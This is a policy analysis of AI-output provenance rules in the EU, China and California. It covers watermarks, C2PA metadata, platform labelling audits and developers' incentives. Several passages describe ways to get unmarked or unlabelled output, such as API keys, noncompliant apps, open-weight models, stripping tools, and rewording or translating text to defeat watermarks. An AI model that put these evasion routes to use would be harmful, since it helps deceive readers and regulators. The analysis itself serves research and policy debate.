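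The companies' terms forbid customers from presenting output as human work, a rule that resembles the promise in Article 9, but the companies have no duty to report customers who break it. Terms also cannot relieve a developer of its own duties. An app company that left out the EU's hidden mark would be liable even if its customers had agreed to take responsibility for marking.

A developer can argue more convincingly than Stability AI did in *Getty* that the customer is responsible for a visible mark, because a customer who turns the mark off in a menu clearly controls whether it appears.

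### Routes around each rule

A customer who cannot remove a mark in one product can often get unmarked output another way. The EU, China and California leave different routes open.

| Route | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid plan or setting | Developer may drop the visible mark but must keep the hidden one | Developer may drop the visible label on request, with a user agreement and logs; the hidden mark stays | Developer may drop the visible mark but must keep the hidden one in images, video and audio |
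| Developer interface | Duty falls on whoever builds an AI system on the model, not on the maker of the model alone | Company offering the interface to the public counts as a service provider | Developer must require licensees to keep the marking ability |
| App built on another company's model | App company must ensure that output carries a hidden mark | App company must label and mark output | App company must mark images, video and audio if the public can use the app |
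| Tool outside the rules | Professional users must still label deep fakes and unreviewed public-interest text | Person posting must declare AI; platform may label the post as suspected AI | Act imposes no duty on the user |

The developer interface, or API, has offered an easy way to avoid visible marks. Roboin Blog reports that videos from OpenAI's API had carried no visible mark even while Sora 2's app added one. Google had a similar arrangement for images. In *Regression*, Lashari complained on Google's forum about visible marks on images, and a reply said that linking a paid API key to AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, would remove them. These routes suit software companies, but individual users with some technical knowledge can use them too.

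Customers who want to avoid the hidden mark can also look for an app that is built on someone else's model and ignores the law. A regulator may eventually catch the app company, but by then the customers may have moved to another app.

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude do not put a logo on their text, so the hidden mark is the one that matters to a dishonest subscriber. tbreak reports that customers cannot opt out of Anthropic's invisible watermark on Claude's text. An agency making a film may accept a hidden mark because it does not spoil the picture, but a subscriber who wants an editor to believe that a person wrote a column wants text without one. The EU does not let developers sell a plan without the hidden mark, though the subscriber could still run an open-weight model at home.

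## Whether provenance marks survive from generation to reader

A mark can also disappear without anyone trying to remove it. Suppose the subscriber illustrates the rent-control column with a photorealistic AI picture of tenants queuing outside a housing office. The magazine publishes the column and posts the picture on a social network. EU law requires the developer to mark the file, and the picture probably counts as a deep fake, so somebody must also give readers a visible label. Whether readers see that label depends on how the file is handled before it reaches them.

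### Two marks on one picture

Several large developers now put two marks in generated pictures. One is a signed C2PA record, which the generator adds much as a signing camera does. The record will not match if someone altered the picture without adding a signed record of the change, or copied the record from a different picture.

The format can hold more detail than the EU requires. Under the Code of Practice published by the European Commission, the metadata needs to record only whether AI generated or manipulated the content. The Code encourages developers to add the company, the system and the time.

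The other mark is an imperceptible watermark. The best known is SynthID, which Google introduced in 2023 and which slightly changes an image's pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise. By November 2025, more than 20 billion items carried it, according to *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025). OpenAI uses both metadata and a watermark because the watermark can survive when the metadata does not (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

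A valid C2PA record is good evidence of which company signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show whether the pictured scene was real. A SynthID watermark shows only that the picture passed through a tool that adds one. If a photographer asks Gemini to remove a lamp-post from a real photograph, the result will carry the watermark, because Google marks edited images as well as generated ones. OpenAI similarly explains that a positive result from its public checker means that its tools generated or exported the content.

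A missing mark is almost no evidence that a picture was made without AI. The picture may come from a developer that uses a different watermark or from an older model that added none, or it may have lost its marks. OpenAI's checker therefore gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

### Between the app and the magazine

The subscriber saves the picture, crops out an odd-looking hand and sends it to the magazine. The metadata will survive only if the editing software supports C2PA. According to OpenAI, a screenshot, a resize, a change of file format or an upload can also remove the metadata.

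The watermark is more likely to survive, but it can fail too. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, found that Google's detector missed the watermark in a photograph of a screen showing an AI image. It also describes a Reuters test in July where Meta's detector failed to recognise some of Meta's own AI images after cropping. Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal.

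The Code lists cropping and filming a screen among the ordinary processing that marks should withstand, as far as technically feasible. If a mark doesn't survive them, a regulator would have to decide whether that breaches the Code or shows the current limits of the technology.

Some people remove marks on purpose, and EBU Spotlight notes that internet users have built tools they say can strip SynthID. Companies that sign the Code may not sell or promote such tools. They must also forbid customers to remove metadata intentionally, although developers of open-source systems need only alert users to this in the documentation. Companies that would sell a watermark remover probably would not sign the Code.

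### Seventeen files on four platforms

On 21 September 2026 Rijsbosch and colleagues tested whether platforms label marked files. They asked ten AI tools for a hyperrealistic picture and video of a person walking down the street. Not every tool could make both, so this produced 17 files, 15 with a machine-readable mark. They posted all of them on Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos on YouTube, then checked after 24 hours for an automatic label.

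The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labelled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. The two files without a machine-readable mark came from Luma, a video and image company, and accounted for seven uploads. Two of those got a label anyway, presumably because the platform used some other clue, such as Luma's visible logo. Of the 52 uploads with a machine-readable mark, 18, or about a third, got no label, although nobody had edited the files or tried to hide anything.

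Some of the failures are hard to excuse. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, and Gutelle (2026) reports that it joined the steering committee behind the standard in July. Two months later it did not label OpenAI's picture or video, though both contained C2PA records that the standard's checking tool could read. X did not label either file from Adobe, which founded the coalition. Only Gemini's files were labelled on every platform.

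Developers also use different formats. Files from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, carried a metadata tag that the C2PA tool could not read, and one of their seven uploads got a label. Commenting on an earlier test, IPTC noted that Meta AI marks its pictures with IPTC's metadata field. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of those pictures, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts and checked the files. The platforms had stripped most of the original marks, but the signals that Google's and OpenAI's checkers look for had survived. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the file, and YouTube did so for some posts. So if a reader saves the queue picture from Instagram, where it has a label, and posts it on X, the new file will probably contain no metadata. X could then label it only by checking for a watermark or guessing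 from the picture.

The Code does little to prevent social networks from removing metadata. A company that signs it must try to preserve metadata when its AI system edits a file, but the Code only encourages the company to do so on a social network it runs. Google must therefore do more to preserve a C2PA record in Gemini than on YouTube.

### Deepfakes that people actually see

Rijsbosch and colleagues also measured labels on posts by ordinary users. At the end of August they searched the four platforms from new accounts, using 15 words linked to public risks, such as "war", "trump" and "migrants", and five words about AI, such as "madewithai". After they removed duplicates and old posts, 10,722 posts remained.

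The researchers then examined a random sample of 500 posts by hand, 125 from each platform. Three of them looked for clear signs of generation or manipulation. They then checked the posts with such signs against the European Commission's definition of a deepfake, judging each as someone with limited digital skills would after watching it once at normal speed. They found 177 generated or manipulated posts, including 75 deepfakes.

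The main result is that only 14 (33%) of the 43 deepfakes that came up in searches for the risk words had a platform label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views and included fabricated war footage and fake segments inside longer compilation videos.

Labels were more common on posts found with AI words, where viewers needed them less because the creators had often already mentioned AI in the caption. Across all the AI-generated or computer-rendered posts in the sample, including those, 58% had a platform label or a notice in the picture itself. Among AI content found with the risk words, the rate ranged from 20% to 50% depending on the platform.

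Visible logos from developers added little disclosure. Of the 141 AI-generated or computer-rendered posts, 31 had a visible notice in the picture, and 14 of those had only the small Gemini sign. In 25 of the 31, a platform label or the caption also disclosed the AI.

| Result in Rijsbosch and colleagues | Instagram | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test uploads labelled | 14 of 17 | 10 of 17 | 7 of 17 | 5 of 8 |
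| Share of all posts found with risk words that had an AI label | 19% | 11% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of all posts found with AI words that had an AI label | 74% | 50% | 18% | 33% |
| Share of labels visible without opening the description | 60% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Share of labels that creators added | 42% | 37% | Unknown | Unknown |

The second and third rows count labels on all posts, including human-made ones, so X's 1% could reflect fewer AI posts as well as poorer labelling. Instagram did best in the upload test, but if its 60% figure in the fourth row also held for the test files, only about half of them would have shown a label on the post itself. Viewers would have had to open the description to learn about the rest.

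The sample has only 43 deepfake posts, so the 33% figure is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 20% and 48%, and the numbers for single platforms are too small to rank them. Keyword searches also do not represent what people see in their feeds, and the audit did not count fakes that platforms had already deleted. The researchers initially disagreed about a fair number of posts and settled the disagreements by discussion.

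The audit probably misses the most convincing fakes. Five posts that the researchers had inspected closely and judged unclear or genuine turned out to have an AI label. If the best fakes also come from people who strip the marks, the true labelling rate is below 33%, but the audit cannot test that.

The upload test used a single account and at most one picture and one video from each tool. It also took place during the EU's grace period for older AI systems, when many developers did not yet have to mark anything.

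### Earlier audits

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran the first comparable upload test in autumn 2025. It posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own in-app tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own generators.

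In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Whether an item got a label depended on the tool that made it, the platform and the device used for the upload.

Instagram's rise from 14% in March to 82% in September is probably partly a real improvement, but the two tests used different samples. Indicator posted many files from three developers, while Rijsbosch and colleagues posted a few files from ten. Results for a single developer can also get worse. According to IPTC, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models in Indicator's March test but missed the one OpenAI video it received in September.

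A platform may read a provenance mark and still not label the content. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator in 2025 that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. That would be worse for readers than a technical failure, because the company would know AI was used and not tell them.

Audits of ordinary posts show more clearly who adds the labels. AI Forensics' June 2025 audit, *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results, compared with 23% on Instagram, where it found only 13 AI posts. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that creators had added most of those labels. They also cite a follow-up on TikTok accounts that mass-produce AI content, where creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok only 1%. By August 2026, platforms were adding roughly 60% of the labels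 on TikTok and Instagram. The samples differ, but the change is large enough to suggest that automatic labelling has grown a great deal.

Political and misleading AI content still often goes unlabeled. AI Forensics' *Artificial Elections 2.0* (2026) found that most of the AI content that parties posted during the French municipal elections had no label, even when it contained a watermark such as SynthID. Science Feedback (2026) found visible AI markings on only 16.5% of AI-generated misinformation across the platforms it examined.

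### Finding the right detector

A reader who doubts the picture of the queue can also check it. Anyone can upload a picture to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. OpenAI, Meta and TikTok have released public checkers too, and EBU Spotlight's survey found that each is built to recognise its own company's output. OpenAI's checker accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but not video. Nvidia's detector for newsrooms is not tied to one developer because it looks for statistical traces of AI in video instead of marks. EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demonstration version.

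Readers usually don't know which tool made a picture, so they may have to try several checkers. A shared watermark reduces the number they need to try. OpenAI adopted SynthID for images in May 2026 and for audio in July. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, also lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and Nvidia as SynthID partners. EBU Spotlight describes Google's detector as working only on Google's output, but Rijsbosch and colleagues used Gemini to find SynthID in pictures from ChatGPT and Runway. Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal.

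C2PA has spread further among developers. In the September test, files from CapCut, Grok, Gemini, Adobe, OpenAI and Runway all contained records that the public C2PA tool could read. Meta's picture did not, although Meta sits on the standard's steering committee.

In August 2026, as the new laws took effect, Indicator and WITNESS examined 13 large providers and could not find a public detector for seven of them. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every image from its own generator. The EU's grace period still covered older systems, but California's duty already applied to providers of this size.

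The Code's signatories have until February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, and they can choose how. They can adopt a standard way of sending queries to every company's detector, put a publicly readable signpost in the content to identify which detector to use, or join a shared detector run by a group of signatories. They can also propose another method that works equally well.

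A signpost would save readers the most effort, since they would need only one query per picture. But most platforms strip metadata, so the signpost needs to be in the picture itself. The Code also requires that the signpost not weaken the other watermarks. A shared detector avoids that problem, but its operators would see what journalists and readers upload, which is one reason the Code bans detectors from keeping copies of uploads.

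The platform audits covered pictures and videos, so nobody knows how often a text watermark would survive the subscriber's and the magazine's edits to the column. OpenAI announced on 5 October that it was extending its marks to text in the EU, not worldwide as observers had expected, so a subscriber in London may still get unmarked text. An editor could submit a PDF of the column to OpenAI's public checker, but it doesn't accept pasted text.

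### What each duty adds

The evidence suggests that developers' marks lead to labels. In the upload test, marked files got labels more often than unmarked ones, though a single company made all the unmarked files. But marking does not guarantee a label, since many intact, marked files in the test got none. The EU's duty on developers may increase the number of labels in ordinary feeds, but this is an inference, because nobody has compared feeds before and after the grace period ended.

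Duties on deployers and users can produce a label even when the file contains no mark. Creators still add about four in ten of the labels on Instagram and TikTok, and before 2026 they added most. But they disclose AI use least when the content is deceptive. Only one of the 43 deepfakes found using risk words mentioned AI in its caption. The French parties left most of their AI content unlabelled, even though some of the files contained evidence of AI use.

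A creator's label also probably stays on the post and does not follow the picture elsewhere. This is an inference, because Rijsbosch and colleagues looked for label data only in files that platforms had labelled automatically. It seems safe, because even those labels rarely left a trace in the downloaded file, except on TikTok.

If every party complied, the picture might carry a developer's logo, a magazine's notice and a platform's label. Massin warns that overlapping labels could confuse people. The audit found overlap in 25 posts, which disclosed AI both in the picture and either on the platform or in the caption. But 29 of the 43 deepfakes found with risk words had no platform label, so missing labels are the larger problem for now.

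A duty on platforms would give the company that displays the picture a reason to read the marks. The audits suggest such a duty is needed, because the platforms had all voluntarily promised or introduced AI labels and still missed many marked files. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator that the March results showed such voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". California's platform duty has not yet started, so its effect is unknown.

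It is less clear whether a platform duty would also lead more developers to mark their output, because a platform could meet a general labelling duty with its own classifier and ignore marks. YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026, and the share of its newest videos with labels then rose sharply. However, YouTube lets creators remove a label that this system has added, but not one based on more reliable signals. A platform that has to defend its labels to creators who object therefore has a good reason to prefer marked files.

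## What each rule leads developers to build

Platforms can read only the marks that developers add to AI-generated content, and those marks might embarrass the developers' customers. Whether developers add marks, and who can check for them, depends largely on the consequences of leaving them out.

### Lost customers and fines

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 3% of its sales wherever it marks text and its rivals do not. If no law requires marking, it has no financial reason to mark text. The EU requires marking only within the EU, so the developer's cheapest way to comply is to mark text only there. If Europeans provide a fifth of its sales, this costs 0.6% of turnover, and less if its rivals in Europe also mark, because customers then have less reason to switch. Marking text everywhere could cost it about as much as the EU's maximum fine for a large company.

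A duty on business customers gives the developer a reason to sell them optional tools. In October 2026 OpenAI let API customers worldwide turn on a text watermark, which is off by default. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying this let customers "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". OpenAI also lets organisations build checks for its image and audio marks into their own software. A watermark that was on by default would annoy customers who don't have to disclose, so making it optional helps the developer keep both them and the customers who do.

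A duty that binds only users could make developers less willing to mark their models' output. A subscriber who risks a fine for hiding AI use will value unmarked text more, and the developer risks nothing by supplying it. The developer's cheapest response is a contract term that passes the duty on, which most companies already have. Developers would also have a reason to keep usage logs if they could use them to show that a particular customer accepted the duty, as under Article 9 of China's measures.

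A disclosure duty on platforms gives developers different incentives. AI labels reduce the number of likes creators get, so a developer whose customers post videos on TikTok may prefer that TikTok does not recognise the videos as AI-generated. A developer that owns a social network has more reason to make its output recognisable. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, add that large developers need to keep AI output out of their training data, because models trained on it can get worse.

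### Fifty image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators more than a year before the EU's duty began. They asked each for a picture of a PhD student and a fake photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's, then searched the files, the documentation and any public code for marks. They found a machine-readable mark in 19 of the 50 (38%), and five of those marked only some of their images.

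| Type of service | Tested | Machine-readable mark on some or all images | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company running its own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App offering others' models under its own name | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Most companies that ran their own models marked their images, while most other services did not. Some apps produced unmarked images even though the maker of the underlying model marked images in its own product. Many of the marks were easy to remove. Twelve services used metadata, which a screenshot removes, and only eight used an invisible watermark. Five of the nine services with visible labels let users remove them by ticking a box or buying a subscription.

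In the September 2026 upload test, nine of the ten tools marked their files. The earlier figure of 38% is not a fair comparison, because the later test mainly covered well-known companies, and eight of the ten companies running their own models already marked pictures in 2025. The law's effect on small apps is harder to judge. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that only three of the 40 services outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country, so many small developers may consider a European fine unlikely.

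### The watermark OpenAI shelved

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a text watermark that does not change how often a model uses each word. The model gives every candidate for the next word a probability, *p*. Software uses a secret key and the previous few words to compute a number, *r*, between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model writes the candidate with the highest *r*^(1/*p*). If "overcast" has *p* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.5, and "grey" has *p* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.8, their scores are about 0.31 and 0.57, so the model writes "grey".

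Averaged over all possible keys, the model still picks each word with its usual probability, but the words it picks tend to have high values of *r*. Someone with the key can recompute those values. They average 0.5 in human writing and wherever the model had only one possible word, but two-thirds where it chose between two equally likely words. If one word in ten was a choice between two equally likely words, the average for the whole passage is about 0.517, which is hard to distinguish from chance unless the passage is long.

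By August 2024, OpenAI had had a text watermark and a detector ready for about a year but was divided over releasing them, according to The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught*, which relied on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The Journal reported that the watermark was 99.9% effective on long enough passages. In OpenAI's surveys, people worldwide supported a detection tool by four to one, but 69% of ChatGPT users expected it to cause false accusations. Nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not. Because that answer assumed a rival without a watermark, it also supports a rule that binds every developer.

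OpenAI's public explanation gave other reasons. Its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) says the company put marks for images, audio and video first because people widely considered those riskier than text. BetaNews' *OpenAI is developing a tool* quotes the company's view that the watermark survived paraphrasing but that bad actors could easily defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or having ChatGPT put a special character between the words and then deleting it. OpenAI also feared that a watermark would stigmatise non-native English speakers who use AI to help them write. It thought signed metadata more promising because a signature does not produce false positives, while even a low error rate would produce many across a large volume of text.

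The ease of evading a text watermark does not by itself explain why OpenAI has not released one for ChatGPT. In 2024 the company began adding C2PA metadata to its DALL-E 3 images, and that metadata is easier to remove. The worry about false positives is more convincing, since a student could lose a degree over a wrong result. The concern about harm to non-native speakers is partly right. Unlike some classifiers, a watermark would not flag someone who wrote unaided in unusual English, but it could expose a person who used ChatGPT only to improve their own draft.

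### Text watermarks under the EU rule

OpenAI's approach closely matches the cheapest course in the invented example. In October 2026 it chose to watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex by default only in the EU, explaining that a regional start gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking an early technology with significant limitations, which is another good reason to start in one region.

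Anthropic chose to watermark Claude's text worldwide because it does not yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region, according to its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that Google was apparently already doing something similar with Gemini's text.

Anthropic's announcement is the nearest thing to a real test of OpenAI's survey. Business Insider found that in the first week, dozens of people posted on X that they had cancelled Claude and gave the watermark as a reason. One of them, Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy, gave up a plan that starts at $100 a month, fearing that the mark would show up in writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic said it had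 seen no rise in cancellations. That suggests a much smaller loss than the survey implied, but it was an early statement from the company itself, and Anthropic had not yet marked its older models.

Customers also care about quality, which gives developers a reason to prefer a faint watermark, although pushing the model harder towards certain words would make the mark easier to detect. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it unacceptable for a tool to sacrifice "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. Anthropic replies that its SynthID watermark changes only the source of the randomness behind word choices. Google DeepMind watermarked some of Gemini's answers in this way and found no significant difference in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

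Copyright gives some customers another reason to avoid watermarks. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* notes that a watermark could become evidence in a dispute about authorship.

OpenAI published detection rates for its text watermark, textGrain. At a target of one false alarm per hundred unmarked passages, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. After someone changed a quarter of the words, detection fell to 17%. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, and students generated 1,000 of them with ChatGPT and then changed a quarter of the words. The detector would catch 170 of those and wrongly flag 90 of the other 9,000, so about a third of the flagged essays would be false alarms.

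OpenAI therefore has a good reason to offer its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations. The restriction also protects its sales, because a hidden mark doesn't affect customers until somebody can check for it. Anthropic has promised a detection API, which would help editors. But on 2 December 2026, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle* that the big companies were still struggling to let people check text. Aaronson told Byrne he was "gratified" by the law but "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors.

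Because the Act requires only what is technically feasible, a developer gains little by improving on the state of the art, though a rival's better method can raise the standard for everyone. The European Commission (2026) judged existing text techniques promising in a study published in May. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would make it harder for other companies to claim they could not do as well.

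### Proofreading, translation and the polish button

Because the EU exempts standard editing from marking, the developer of a general chatbot must either separate editing from other work or mark everything.

Anthropic watermarks all of Claude's output. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, points out that this includes text Claude has only proofread, which the Act exempts. Anthropic explained the next day that the watermark attaches only to words Claude chooses, so light proofreading may leave too few marked words to detect. The method therefore roughly follows the proofreading exemption automatically. Translation is also exempt, but translated text carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. This affects some of the non-native speakers OpenAI said in 2024 it was worried about.

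A developer could please writers who want only proofreading or translation by offering a separate button for each and leaving the results unmarked. The risk is that it would also add a "polish" button that turns rough notes into a finished column, and leave that unmarked too. An inspector could test for this by pasting in a clumsy draft and checking how much of the original wording remained.

Developers could also divide the output into small pieces. An app that suggests one sentence at a time might never produce a passage above the EU code's 200-token threshold, even if the subscriber accepted forty twenty-word suggestions to write the entire rent-control column. A regulator would have to argue that the whole session was one output.

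The exemption could also lead to better editing tools. A program that suggests individual corrections keeps more of the writer's own words than one that rewrites the whole page, and its developer has less text to mark.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs its own model can make sure the watermarking code runs too. That code usually sits outside the model, so anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the code. Signed metadata has a worse problem, because a signing key distributed with a public model would let anyone sign any content.

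The EU exempts open-source AI systems from much of the AI Act but not from Article 50, so a volunteer who puts a free image app online has the same marking duty as Google. A company that publishes only a model, without an app, has no such duty, although the European Commission encourages it to build marking into the model. The Commission also says that makers of models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, may have to include marking among their measures against that risk. For most open developers, the easiest course is therefore to publish the model and leave marking to whoever builds an app on it.

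The 2025 test suggests that many app builders will not watermark images. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs included watermarking code with some of their open models, but many apps that used their models produced images without the watermark. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest that the Commission could treat a company offering a ready-to-use API as a provider, which would cover many model makers but not those who only publish weights. They also suggest that Hugging Face might be a provider when visitors can run a model on its site.

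Legislators could go further and make a model's developer liable for unmarked output wherever it appears. Because developers cannot stop people from altering a model they have downloaded, the only safe response would be not to publish it. Researchers and small companies would lose access to new models, while anyone who wanted unmarked text could keep using the old ones. California instead prohibits knowingly hosting models that do not mark their output, which gives developers of open models a reason to train the mark into them.

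Researchers have had partial success building watermarks into the models themselves. In 2023, Fernandez and colleagues introduced Stable Signature, a method that retrains the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels. Every picture then carries a hidden signature, and there is no separate watermarking code to delete. In 2024, Hu and colleagues removed the signature by retraining that part again, without much damage to the pictures. For text, Gu and colleagues trained models to imitate a watermarked model. The models learned to produce the watermark but lost it after further training on ordinary text.

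Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Raykova (2024) watermarked a language model's text by altering the model's weights directly. They proved that an attacker whose knowledge is limited in certain ways cannot remove the watermark without ruining the text. In tests on two small models, changing the weights enough to cut detection to 50% reduced the text's quality score to zero. This is the most encouraging result for a text watermark built into a model's weights, but someone could still use a good unmarked model to reword the output.

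Pop reports in *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* that open-source developers have raised concerns about compliance and vulnerability. Compliance is a burden for volunteers, who have to provide a detector as well as a mark. A public detector can also help attackers, who can keep editing a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. OpenAI's release of textGrain could make marking easier for volunteers but would not stop someone from switching the watermark off.

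### Refusing a name and admitting to being a machine

A duty to mark output gives a developer no reason to care whose name appears on it. The rent-control column complies with Article 50(2) if it carries a watermark, even when the app has put a real columnist's byline on it. The law of false attribution and passing off gives the developer a reason to care, because it can be liable when its product supplies the name. *Getty* gives it another, because the court held Stability AI responsible for marks that users had not asked for. A developer worried about such claims would remove features that add bylines and might train its model to decline requests for "a new column by" a living writer.

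Developers have already adopted similar rules for pictures. When OpenAI introduced DALL-E 3 in 2023, it said the model would decline requests for images in the style of a living artist. No disclosure law required this, though artists were then suing other image companies over copying. Some of the companies in the 2025 test refused to make the fake Trump photograph, and Rijsbosch and colleagues describe refusal as an alternative to labelling. A developer that labels only deepfakes needs software to recognise requests for them, and it can just as easily use that software to refuse them.

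Refusing to write under a real person's name is harder to justify. Press officers draft articles for ministers, columnists use chatbots for their own columns, and parodists borrow names openly. The model cannot check whether the named person has agreed. A dishonest user can ask for a column without a byline and add the name afterwards, so a refusal would mostly inconvenience honest users. Refusing makes more sense in an app that publishes what it writes, because the app itself puts the name before readers.

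Developers train models to admit to being AI. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, the model should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. But the constitution's honesty rules cover Claude's own sincere assertions, and persuasive writing that a user requests does not count as lying. Claude can therefore write the column in the subscriber's voice without adding a notice, and the magazine's readers have no chance to ask Claude whether an AI wrote it.

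Article 50(1) of the AI Act turns a similar rule into law for conversations. Developers must design systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The Commission applies this to AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and name the person it acts for. If the subscriber's agent emails the magazine to offer the column, the editor should therefore learn, without needing a detector, that a machine is writing on the subscriber's behalf.

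Developers can avoid this notice by having the subscriber approve and send each email. The Commission accepts that an AI-written message needs no notice when a human has properly reviewed it and sent it as the main correspondent, but not when a human merely could have intervened. A "review and send" button that subscribers click without reading would probably not qualify. The notice would cover the agent's email and not the attached column, but an editor who saw the notice would have an obvious reason to ask who wrote the column.
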